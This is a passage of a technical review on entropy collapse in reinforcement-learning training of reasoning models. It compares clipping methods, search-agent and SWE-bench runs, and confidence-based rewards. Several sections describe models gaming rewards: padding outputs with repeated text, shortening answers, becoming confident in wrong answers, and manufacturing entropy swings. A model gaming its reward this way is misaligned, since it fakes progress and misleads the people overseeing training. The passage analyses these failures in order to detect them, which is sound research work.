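A better test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether the model still improves. Under the formula with fixed constants, it could not. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* ran this test on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It set a floor at the starting entropy, measured on 1,000 training prompts. When entropy was below the floor, the trainer added an entropy bonus and kept increasing its weight. When entropy was above the floor, the trainer switched the bonus off and reduced the weight for its next use. Entropy fell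 sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

Results from Cui and colleagues' own remedy, KL-Cov, also suggest that the ceiling $b - a$ depends on the training recipe and that changing the recipe can raise it. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed at more than ten times the level where the ordinary run flattened out, and test scores were higher.

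Very low entropy doesn't always mean poor performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77.2% for the best method. The relation between entropy and accuracy also varies by task. In *Revisiting Entropy*, which used only mathematical training data, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy across training was −0.89 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 0.63 on instruction following and 0.42 on AIME 2024. On the other four mathematics benchmarks it was between −0.15 and 0.09. A developer who tracked only coding scores would have taken falling entropy as a good sign.

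### What low entropy costs

The clearest drawback of falling entropy is that responses become less diverse. Low entropy can also slow further learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that entropy limits the size of the policy gradient, so a model with very little entropy left can change little.

Entropy collapse can also worsen calibration, meaning here whether a model gives higher probability to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy* compared the average log-probability per token for the two groups. The untrained model generally favoured its correct responses. After GRPO, both groups had higher probabilities and the gap between them had narrowed. Pushing entropy down with a negative bonus narrowed the gap further, while a positive bonus lessened the narrowing. The paper calls the link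 between entropy and calibration a potential correlation, but changing the bonus is an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation would. Someone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would lose information as entropy collapses, even if accuracy held.

### Clip-higher and Clip-Cov

In 2025 the DAPO team blamed the upper clipping limit for the entropy collapse in its early runs. Its remedy, clip-higher, raised only that limit's $\varepsilon$, from 0.2 to 0.28. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) writes the resulting band for the probability ratio $\rho$ as

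$$\text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

In *Revisiting Entropy*, the same change prevented the collapse and made entropy rise during training. Loosening the lower limit to 0.28 instead produced the worst collapse of any setting, since rare tokens with negative advantages could then lose more probability. Going from one update per batch to four made entropy fall faster under the standard band and rise faster under clip-higher. An alarm threshold from one run may therefore fire far too early or too late in another that differs only in these settings.

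Clip-higher loosens the limit for every token, while Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, acts only on tokens with a high covariance between probability and advantage, the ones that reduce entropy most. In the procedure given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the trainer calculates each token's contribution to the covariance, randomly picks a small share of the tokens whose value lies in a chosen range, and sets their loss to zero. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest values, which discourages large changes without blocking them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* sets the share of tokens for KL-Cov at 0.02%.

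The verl page reports average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Clip-higher barely changed the smaller model's average, and the model's AIME 2024 score fell from 21.2 to 18.1. Cui and colleagues were comparing clip-higher with their own methods, which they may have tuned more carefully.

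*Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a failed Clip-Cov run in which a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Over the same period, responses lengthened to the token limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. In most updates around the failure, all rewards within each group were equal, so every advantage was zero and Clip-Cov had no tokens to act on. The paper suggests that nearly every rollout was failing, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from. Clip-Cov couldn't correct this because it can only remove part of an update.

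### Five versions of a search agent

The most detailed account of entropy failures comes from Verma, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma, the sole author, used one or a few GPUs and often ran each setting with only one random seed, so differences between settings could be due to chance.

Version 1 had no entropy control, and its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group grew more alike and received similar scores, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. The run did not crash, and the reward could still look acceptable.

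Verma's first fix was a constant bonus for entropy. In version 2 the bonus was too large, and the model learned to earn it by spreading probability over many tokens until its text became incoherent. Version 3 had a smaller bonus and was also unstable, though Verma's descriptions of it conflict. Verma writes in one table that the pressure towards collapse returned, but in another describes a slower explosion after a temporary peak in accuracy.

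Small constant bonuses reduced the collapse in the mathematics runs of *Revisiting Entropy*, so Verma's conclusion that no constant bonus can work is too strong for other tasks. Verma's reason is that the downward pressure on entropy changes during training. The adaptive bonus in *Revisiting Entropy* avoids this problem because its weight changes with the measured entropy.

Version 4 used clip-higher, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Verma warns that in a short test run, a delayed collapse is easy to mistake for a solution.

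Version 5 added Clip-Cov. Entropy oscillated, then fell slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64 at step 750, without collapsing or exploding. Verma's overview chart interpolates between logged values, so it is more reliable for the start and end points of each run than for the curve between them.

This stability is hard to attribute to Clip-Cov alone, because version 5 also had a new reward that gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. When Verma kept that reward and turned Clip-Cov off, the run did not collapse and entropy persisted, but accuracy moved erratically. A run rewarded only for the overlap between its answer and the correct one collapsed. The new reward may therefore have contributed much to keeping entropy up.

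The accuracy gains are uncertain too. Between steps 500 and 750, version 5 improved by 8.4 percentage points on one question set and 5.6 on another. Each set had about 36 questions, so these gains amount to three and two more correct answers, respectively. Version 5's step-750 score on the second set was 66.7% on this small test, 55.6% on a larger test with 500 questions per set, and 44.0% in a later re-evaluation. Version 5 remained the best of the five versions.

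### Collapse on software bugs

The fastest collapse in Verma's runs happened on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The reward was 1 if a repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise, and a 14-billion-parameter model almost never passed them. In the first run, SW1, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and the outputs shrank to about four tokens. Based on such runs, Verma later described a slide in entropy from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a warning sign.

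The second run added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty and did not collapse. Training collapsed again in the fifth, SW5, which used more problems and a constant learning rate. Verma attributes this collapse to updates that stayed at full size while entropy fell. SW6 lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve and was still stable at step 146, when Verma stopped it.

Verma says that each of these versions changed one thing, but SW6 also had stronger Clip-Cov, a lower starting learning rate, a different KL setting and a limit of ten turns. Any of these differences might have prevented the collapse. A constant learning rate is a plausible cause of SW5's failure, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

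SW6 was stable but learned little. Its entropy fell steadily from 0.508 to 0.296, still well above any level that would have looked dangerous, while the average reward stayed near 0.18. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The reward included points for activity such as running commands and producing edits, so the model could earn some reward without fixing a bug.

### When entropy rises

Entropy can also rise in some failing runs. Verma lists "entropy collapses, then explodes" as a symptom, and the DAPO team saw entropy grow along with long rollouts full of gibberish. Both accounts suggest that a late rise means the model is losing coherence, but neither gives the number of steps between the rise and the failure.

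A rise in entropy can also be healthy or deliberate. With the adaptive bonus in *Revisiting Entropy*, entropy fell and then rose while accuracy improved. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, entropy increases when rare responses earn the reward. This should happen when a model finds a better approach to problems it used to fail, but it would also happen if the model found an unusual response that exploited a faulty grader. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the entropy curve, and has to read the newly rewarded rollouts or score them with an independent grader.

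### Mismatch between the sampler and the trainer

Software can also make entropy and reward go wrong, when the sampling engine and the trainer have the same weights but give a token different probabilities.

Suppose a token has a probability of 2% in the sampling engine and 1% in the trainer. It turns up twice as often as the trainer assumes, so its advantages have twice the intended influence. If the trainer itself computes both probabilities in the clipping ratio, the ratio still starts at exactly 1, so clipping won't detect the error.

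Verma measured how far several compressed sampling engines diverged from a full-precision one. Storing weights and activations as 8-bit integers gave a KL divergence of 0.0055, which Verma considered safe. Storing the weights in 4 bits gave 6.86, and that engine differed from the full-precision one on 42.8% of tokens. Compressing the stored results for earlier tokens to 8-bit floating point gave 7.61. Text from a badly matched engine can still look normal, so a developer reading samples would probably miss the problem.

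A related problem affects mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In Verma's runs, roughly 10% of tokens went to different subnetworks after a single update, so the clipping ratio for those tokens compared results from different subnetworks. Verma's first run of this kind collapsed at step 10, but a later short run of the same model stayed healthy, so the instability also depends on other settings.

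Changing the grader will not fix these faults, because they are unrelated to the reward's design. Before blaming the reward for an unexpected change in entropy, a developer should compute the token probabilities in both programs, using the same checkpoint and a fixed set of rollouts, and compare them.

### How much warning entropy gives

A useful alarm must come some training steps before the visible failure. Verma claims that most failed runs give 30 to 100 steps of warning, but that figure covers five metrics together (entropy, reward and its spread, KL divergence, gradient size and formatting errors) and isn't a measured lead time for entropy. The most specific interval in the book is for another metric, the number of turns per question. In a related series of search-agent runs, that number jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell.

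Verma suggests intervening when entropy has been below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps. The table shows the result of applying that rule to Verma's own runs, assuming entropy fell steadily where only its start and end values are known.

| Run | When the rule would fire | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent, version 1 | About step 196 | Learning stalled, at no stated step |
| Search agent, version 5 | Never | Stable to step 750 |
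| SW1 | About step 35 | Outputs had collapsed by about step 30 |
| SW6 | Never | Stable, but little learning |
| COMBO, a mixture-of-experts run | Once entropy settled between 0.05 and 0.08 | Held-out scores were still rising |

So the rule would have missed the fastest collapse until it was over, and it would have stopped a run that was succeeding. Verma did end COMBO early because of its entropy, and discovered only after resuming it that its held-out scores were still climbing. SW5 has no usable lead time, since one of Verma's tables puts the collapse at steps 18 to 22 and another puts this type of failure between steps 80 and 200.

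The mathematics papers don't give a better figure. In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the entropy loss and most of the performance gain came in the first 200 of roughly 2,400 steps, but those runs levelled off rather than broke down. In *Revisiting Entropy*, the collapse and the early plateau in accuracy appeared together. The accuracy readings for the failed Clip-Cov run are 400 steps apart, too far apart to show a warning of 30 or even 100 steps.

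Falling entropy is hard to interpret because successful learning also lowers entropy. A model that used to try three methods on a problem, two of them wrong, should become more certain once it learns which one works. On problems it has mastered, every rollout in a group is correct, so the reward spread is zero, and entropy is low. A collapsed model that fails the same way every time also has low entropy and zero reward spread.

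Accuracy on a probe set separates these two cases, but it may miss a model that still answers well while losing alternative solutions. To check for this, a developer can measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. In *Revisiting Entropy*, more updates per batch raised the training reward and slightly improved average accuracy, but pass@64 fell. If entropy and pass@64 fall together while average accuracy holds, the model is probably losing solutions it used to find.

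## Length and repetition when a model is rewarded for its own confidence

In ordinary training, entropy falls as a side effect of rewarding correct answers. Some researchers reward low entropy directly, because correct answers are expensive to collect and may not be available for the hardest problems. The trainer instead scores each rollout by the model's confidence while writing it, or by how well the rollouts agree. In several of these methods the reward is a health metric, so a developer learns little from watching it improve. The developer can learn more about what goes wrong from trace length and repetition, although length can move in either direction.

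### Rewards without correct answers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rewards. One is majority voting, which gives 1 to every rollout that reaches the most common final answer for its problem and 0 to the rest. The other four use the probabilities the model assigned while writing. In the table, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it wrote, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

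| Reward | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Average distance from $U$, a distribution that gives every token the same probability |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | Average token entropy with the sign reversed |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t(y_t)$ | Average log-probability of the tokens in the response |
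| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Probability of the whole response |

The two entropy rewards differ in whether they depend on which token the model chooses. In the earlier example, where two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the token entropy is 0.325 nats whichever one the model writes. The trajectory-level reward uses the log-probability of the chosen token, which is −0.105 for the likely token and −2.303 for the unlikely one, so it also favours likely choices.

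Under any of these rewards, a wrong answer scores as high as an equally confident right one. He et al. prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority voting pushes the model towards whichever answer was most common at the start. If every update reached its optimum, each would multiply the odds of that answer by the same factor. With a factor of 2.72, an answer that starts with 40% of the probability would have 64% after one update and 83% after two, whether or not it was correct.

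They also used the trajectory-level reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time. When the model always chose the most likely token, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

### Why a product favours short answers and an average favours repetition

The sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, each at most 1, so an extra token can never raise it. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.7 at every token has a sequence probability of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. A hundred-token answer at 0.95 per token has a sequence probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006. The model is less confident in each token of the short answer, but the short answer's reward is almost five times as large. GRPO therefore gives the short answer the higher advantage, even though both rewards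 are small.

An average works differently. If a trace of $T$ tokens has an average entropy of $m$, adding a token with entropy $h$ changes the average to

$$\frac{Tm + h}{T+1}$$

This is lower than $m$ whenever $h$ is lower than $m$, so the model gains from adding any token that is more predictable than the trace so far. Repetition easily produces such tokens, because a model that has written the same phrase several times usually gives the next copy a very high probability.

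For example, a trace might have 80 tokens of reasoning at 0.6 nats each and a 20-token answer at 0.1 nats each, for an average entropy of 0.5 nats. If the model then adds 300 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99 against a single alternative at 0.01, those tokens have an entropy of 0.056 nats each and the average falls to 0.167. The reward rises from −0.5 to −0.167, although the model is no more certain about the problem. Under the sequence-probability reward, the same padding would cut the reward to about a twentieth of its previous value (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049).

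The model could also delete the 80 tokens of reasoning and write only the answer, which would lower the average to 0.1. It can therefore cheat an entropy reward by either lengthening or shortening its output.

### Failure patterns in mathematics

He et al. tested the five rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem, a cap of 7,168 tokens and no KL penalty, and tuned the settings separately for each reward. They tracked entropy, mean response length, accuracy on three mathematics competitions, and label accuracy. Label accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer (for majority voting) or the most confident rollout (for the other rewards) is correct.

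The model failed in three ways:

- With sequence probability, entropy fell and the answers became too short.
- With either entropy reward, the model lowered its entropy by filling its responses with repeated text.
- With self-certainty or majority voting, performance declined slowly, label accuracy stayed higher, and the model did not collapse within one pass through the data (roughly 270 steps).

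A developer could not have told from entropy alone which failure was under way. Length and repetition would have distinguished the first two failures, but neither clearly indicates the slow decline.

He and colleagues suggest that normalizing for length, for instance by using the average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But the average log-probability is the trajectory-level entropy reward in the same comparison, and that reward led to repetition, so the change would probably replace overly short answers with repetitive ones.

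Majority voting is harder to exploit with padding because it depends only on final answers. At first, training with it matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while competition accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, He and colleagues' term for the share of rollouts the vote scored correctly, also fell. It equals 1 minus the grader-disagreement rate $D$, with the correct answer as the independent grader.

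Reward accuracy can fall even when the model's skill does not. Suppose all eight rollouts on a problem are wrong and three share the most common answer. The vote wrongly rewards those three and correctly gives the other five nothing, so reward accuracy is 62.5%. If training makes all eight agree on that wrong answer, reward accuracy drops to zero, although the model was already wrong every time. A developer who has the correct answers should therefore plot true accuracy next to the disagreement rate.

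### How soon the collapse comes

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Even with He and colleagues' most stable settings, the model collapsed at around step 1,000. In the majority-voting runs, 32 rollouts per problem led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 rollouts within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed the full pass without collapsing. Splitting each batch into updates on single examples caused collapse within 20 steps. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

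The starting model matters too. Under majority voting, reward accuracy fell close to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size distilled from R1. Qwen2.5-1.5B had started with higher entropy, so high initial entropy did not prevent the collapse.

He et al. propose using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RL. Across seven models, later collapses were associated with larger gains. The researchers define reward accuracy by comparing each score with the correct answer, although they say the test needs no correct answers.

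The amount of training data made the clearest difference. He and colleagues ran majority voting for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and exploited the reward with 512 or more. They repeated the 32-, 128- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds. The KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A developer would struggle to choose an alarm threshold between values this close.

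Another experiment trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, label accuracy on these problems was zero, but accuracy had improved on two competitions outside the training set. A developer who watched only the training problems would have stopped a run that was helping. The probe set gives better evidence in this case, because the model learned wrong answers to the 32 problems without losing its general ability.

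### Collapse in both directions on code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained the same distilled DeepSeek model on 6,753 programming problems. They tested self-certainty, the two entropy rewards and probability disparity, which is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They left out majority voting because correct programs can differ widely in their text, which makes agreement hard to define. The comparison run used ordinary GRPO with a reward for passing tests. All runs had a cap of 8,192 tokens.

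By step 100, mean response length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 with the four confidence rewards, and to about 5,300 in the run rewarded for passing tests. Words associated with reasoning also became less frequent with the confidence rewards. The model grew more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so its confidence became less useful for telling them apart.

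In an appendix, Jin and colleagues report a different outcome for the same default settings. With 16 rollouts per problem, three of the four rewards led to outputs near the token cap, while 8 or 12 rollouts led to short ones. The appendix's temperature tests also include the default settings, but every run in those tests ended with short outputs. Jin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the direction of the collapse may vary even between runs with identical settings.

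The token-level entropy reward did worst when the trainer reused each batch of rollouts three times instead of once. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 15.8% at step 20, then fell to 8.3%. The final outputs averaged about 8,174 tokens, and their trajectory entropy (the average negative log-probability per token) was about 0.007 nats. A whole output therefore contained about 57 nats, roughly as much as 55 tokens did early in training, when the average was 1.05 nats per token.

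A separate test used each batch once and compared runs with and without a KL penalty, set at a coefficient of 0.005. The run without the penalty ended with outputs of about 8,100 tokens and 13.9% accuracy, while the run with it ended with 1,038 tokens and 12.7%. The penalty turned a maximum-length collapse into a short-answer collapse without improving final accuracy, though it did improve final accuracy slightly for trajectory-level entropy and probability disparity. None of these runs reused batches, so they don't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the fall to 8.3%.

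A change in symptoms can also be mistaken for a cure when a model isn't rewarded for its own confidence. *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), a developer's log of training an 8-billion-parameter model on ARC puzzles, describes outputs that grew longer after about 5,000 steps until they hit a cap of 1,024 tokens. Many were repetitive, so the developer added a repetition penalty, and the model then began producing gibberish. Someone tracking only the repetition rate might have thought the penalty had worked.

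### Reading trace length with the other metrics

The table shows how some of Jin and colleagues' runs ended. The runs stopped at different steps, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Reward | Setting | Final length in tokens | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Each batch used three times | About 3,600 | 17.8% | 17.7% |
| Token-level entropy | Each batch used three times | About 8,174 | 15.8% | 8.3% |
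| Probability disparity | Each batch used three times | About 8,150 | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Trajectory-level entropy | KL penalty | About 1,170 | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Self-certainty | Default | 607 | 15.2% | 9.3% |

Output length alone does not identify a failing run. Two runs ended at 14.2% accuracy, one with outputs of about 1,170 tokens and the other with outputs of about 8,150. The token-level entropy run also ended with outputs of more than 8,100 tokens, but its accuracy was 8.3%.

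Whether length rises or falls is not a reliable warning either. In the self-certainty runs with eight and 12 rollouts, length fell by more than half, to between 3,000 and 3,200 tokens, well before any large drop in accuracy, which was still 14.6% and 14.2%. But length also fell by about half in the best run in the table, which learned from tests and finished at 17.7%, so an alarm for a 50% drop would have stopped that run as well.

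A developer therefore needs to read length alongside three other metrics. The share of truncated outputs matters most when outputs are long. The code model averaged about 7,300 tokens at the start, so its mean length could rise by only 12% before reaching the cap, and even severe padding would look like modest growth on a chart. Near the cap, however, mean length is very informative about truncation. With an average of 8,174 tokens, 18 below the cap, at most 1.8% of outputs could have stopped 1,000 or more tokens early.

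When outputs get shorter, fewer are truncated, which usually looks like an improvement, so it can help to track repetition as well. In Jin and colleagues' main comparison, the repetition rate rose from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0% in the four runs with confidence rewards, all of which failed, but only to 0.2% in the healthy run, which was rewarded for passing tests. An alarm set at 10% would have missed all four failing runs, while an alarm for any doubling would also have flagged the healthy one. An alarm for a tenfold rise would have flagged only the failing runs, though a threshold chosen after seeing the results may not work elsewhere.

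If traces get shorter while accuracy on the probe set holds or rises, the model has probably become more efficient. If accuracy falls, the model is probably skipping useful reasoning.

If a warning comes late, the model may not recover fully. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from the self-certainty run and trained them for 40 more steps with a reward for passing tests. The step-50 checkpoint reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% of a run rewarded for passing tests from the start, but the checkpoints from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. The damage depended on the original reward, since a step-105 checkpoint trained on token-level entropy recovered to 14.8%.

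### Entropy rewards for correct answers only

Two methods offer evidence that training on entropy can be useful. Both still check the final answer and reward low or falling entropy only when it is correct, so a model can't earn the entropy bonus by confidently repeating a wrong answer. But both methods need the correct answers that confidence rewards were meant to replace.

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, penalize the level of entropy in the reasoning. If the reasoning in a correct response has higher average entropy than the final answer, the trainer deducts the difference from the reward. For example, with a base reward of 1 and average entropies of 0.5 nats for the reasoning and 0.2 nats for the answer, the reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An incorrect response gets a small fixed score.

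PEAR shortened responses by 37.8% to 59.4% across three models. Compared with the same models before training, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.2 points for the smallest model and fell by 0.5 and 0.9 points for the other two. PEAR's averages were 1.3 to 2.6 points lower than those of models trained with ordinary GRPO on the same problems, so the shorter responses may have reduced the gain from RL.

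PEAR also tests penalizing entropy in the reasoning while ignoring it in the answer, and penalizing it in both. Accuracy fell in each case. The paper describes the danger as reward gaming, in which the model lowers entropy indiscriminately. Under PEAR's chosen formula, the model can still game the reward by raising the entropy of its final answer, which also reduces the penalty. Answer entropy did rise slightly during training, which the paper interprets as desirable flexibility.

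Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward falls in entropy from one token to the next. They had observed that correct traces contain more frequent and larger drops than incorrect ones. A drop might occur, for example, when the model settles on a formula after considering several. For a reasoning trace of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_t \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - 0.01,\ 0)}{\log(T+1)}$$

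A correct answer earns 1 + 0.3 × ERR, up to 1.5, and an incorrect one earns 0.1. A second phase of training replaces the ERR bonus with a bonus for correct responses that are shorter than others in their group.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of four ERR+ runs averaged 68.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for GRPO and 63.0% before training. It also used 25% fewer tokens than GRPO. The four runs averaged 66.1%, a better guide to what another developer could expect. ERR+ also beat GRPO by 2.3 to 3.1 points on three larger models.

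Jiang and colleagues also tested PEAR and found losses of 4.1 and 4.8 points on two Qwen3 models, far more than the PEAR paper reported. Most of the difference came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 17 correct answers to 10 on AIME (56.7% to 33.3%), which accounts for the entire drop in its average. This result is a reason for caution about PEAR, but it isn't strong evidence that PEAR harms reasoning in general.

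Under the published ERR+ formula, a trace of 1,612 tokens, the average on the GSM8K arithmetic benchmark after the first phase, reaches the maximum reward with only about 12 nats of total entropy drops, using natural logarithms. The average trace had about 281. Nearly every correct trace should therefore have earned the same 1.5, so the bonus could not have favoured one over another. The training code may differ from the published formula, but without an explanation, the accuracy gains are weak evidence that rewarding entropy drops improves reasoning.

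Requiring a correct answer did not prevent every collapse. When Jiang and colleagues divided the total drops by the trace length instead of its logarithm, average accuracy fell to 48.6%, below the untrained model's 63.0%, and responses shrank from 6,818 tokens to 2,063.

### What ERR+'s check for gaming can show

A model could exploit a reward for entropy drops by repeatedly creating uncertainty and then resolving it. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues measured the ratio of total entropy increases to total drops (the Up/Drop ratio) and counted how often entropy changed direction in each trace. They expected both to rise if the model was exploiting the reward. The ratio stayed near 1, and the direction changes fell from 1,013 per trace with GRPO to 683 after the first phase and 610 after the second.

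The ratio can't detect this kind of gaming in a long trace. Total rises minus total drops must equal the final entropy minus the initial entropy. If that difference is at most 2 nats and the drops total 281, the ratio must be between 0.99 and 1.01, apart from a small effect of the 0.01 threshold. A trace whose entropy switched between 0.1 and 0.9 nats throughout would also have a ratio of about 1.

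The count of direction changes is more informative, but the traces also became shorter, so it needs adjusting for length. Dividing by the average response length gives about 44 changes per 100 tokens for GRPO, 42 after the first phase and 46 after the second. This is evidence against the model adding many extra cycles, but it can't rule out that the model makes the same number of swings and exaggerates each one. The number of drops larger than 0.5 nats rose from 6.5 to 14.2 per 100 reasoning tokens over the two phases, which could reflect either clearer decisions or larger artificial swings.

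Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the drops mark useful reasoning. Jiang and colleagues took correct traces, deleted long stretches without large drops, and had the model continue from what remained. The answer stayed correct 72.4% of the time before training and 84.8% after both phases. But the remaining text may sometimes have contained the answer, in which case the model only had to copy it.

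A more direct check would compare entropy drops in correct and incorrect traces again after training. If incorrect traces had as many large drops as correct ones, the model would have learned to produce the drops without the reasoning that used to accompany them.

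## Generic reasoning behind stable entropy in the RAGEN-2 experiments

A model's reasoning traces can vary between attempts yet have almost nothing to do with the problem in the prompt. On any puzzle, such a model might write "I should plan a safe route first" in one attempt and "Let me think about the best path" in another, without mentioning where the obstacles are. Token entropy looks healthy because the wording varies. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. The paper's lay summary compares it to a student who memorizes one essay structure and uses it for every question.

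RAGEN-2 studied models trained as agents, which usually act over several turns and see the result of each action. The two main games were Sokoban, in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, in which it crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. Most runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model for up to 400 steps, with 8 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The main algorithm was PPO, the older method that GRPO is based on. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward.

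### What entropy leaves out

Let $X$ be the prompt, including everything the agent has seen and written so far, and let $Z$ be the reasoning that follows. A standard identity splits the variety of the reasoning in two:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the variety of the traces across all prompts. $H(Z \mid X)$, the conditional entropy, is their variety for a fixed prompt. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, is how much can be inferred from a trace about its prompt. Token entropy reflects only the conditional entropy, so it can stay level while mutual information falls to zero.

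For example, suppose two prompts, A and B, are equally common and only four traces are possible. The table gives values, in nats, for the four regimes that Wang and colleagues distinguish.

| Regime | Traces for A | Traces for B | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Template collapse | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Compressed reasoning | Always 1 | Always 3 | 0 | 0.693 |
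| Low-entropy collapse | Always 1 | Always 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same conditional entropy, but in the second row the trace contains no information about the prompt. Collapse can also be partial. Wang and colleagues prove that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the traces for every prompt comes from one shared template, mutual information falls to at most $1-\alpha$ times its earlier value. For example, if 40% of traces are generic, at least 40% of the mutual information is lost.

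### Scoring each trace under every prompt

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, because there are too many possible traces. RAGEN-2 estimates it by cross-scoring the traces in a batch. For each trace, the program computes how likely the model would be to write that exact text after the trace's own prompt and after every other prompt in the batch. A trace that depends on its prompt should be most likely under that prompt.

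Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces for which the true prompt gives the highest likelihood. A second estimate uses the size of the difference. For a trace $Z$ of $|Z|$ tokens from prompt $i$, in a batch of $P$ prompts, it is

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\left[\ln p(Z \mid X_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z \mid X_j)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the matched score, and the second is the marginal score, based on the trace's average likelihood over all prompts in the batch. The program averages the difference between the two scores over all traces. The result is close to zero if every trace is about equally likely under every prompt.

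Suppose a batch has three prompts and one ten-token trace for each, with these log-likelihoods:

| Trace | Under A | Under B | Under C | Best match | Matched minus marginal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | −10 | −14 | −15 | A | 0.107 |
| From B | −12 | −11 | −13 | B | 0.069 |
| From C | −9 | −11 | −10 | A | −0.031 |

For the trace from A, the logarithm of the average of the three likelihoods is −11.07. Per token, the matched score is −1.000 and the marginal score is −1.107, a difference of 0.107. The trace from C is more likely under A than under its own prompt, so its difference is negative. Retrieval accuracy is 67%, and the average difference is about 0.05 nats per token.

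If a model's traces contained no information about the prompt, retrieval accuracy would be $1/P$ for $P$ prompts, which is 33% for the three prompts here. Wang and colleagues give a chance level of 1.56% for 64 prompts. With the 8 prompts in their usual training batch, it would be 12.5%, so retrieval accuracies from batches of different sizes aren't comparable.

Trace length affects the second estimate because the difference for one trace can't exceed $\ln P$ divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.110 in the example. If traces become half as long, that limit doubles, and the estimate can rise even though the prompts are no easier to identify from the traces. Retrieval accuracy is therefore the better measure when a model's traces are getting shorter.

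*RAGEN-2* describes these proxies as needing no additional inference pass, which seems to understate the computation required. They need no new text, but generating a trace gives its likelihood only under its own prompt. Scoring a batch of 128 traces against 8 prompts requires 1,024 scores, and the original rollouts supply only 128 of them. For long traces, a developer would probably want to score a small sample from the probe set.

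### Mutual information and entropy during training

In the team's main comparison, retrieval accuracy in the run without their remedy fell early, before the success rate did. The paper doesn't report how many steps separated the two declines.

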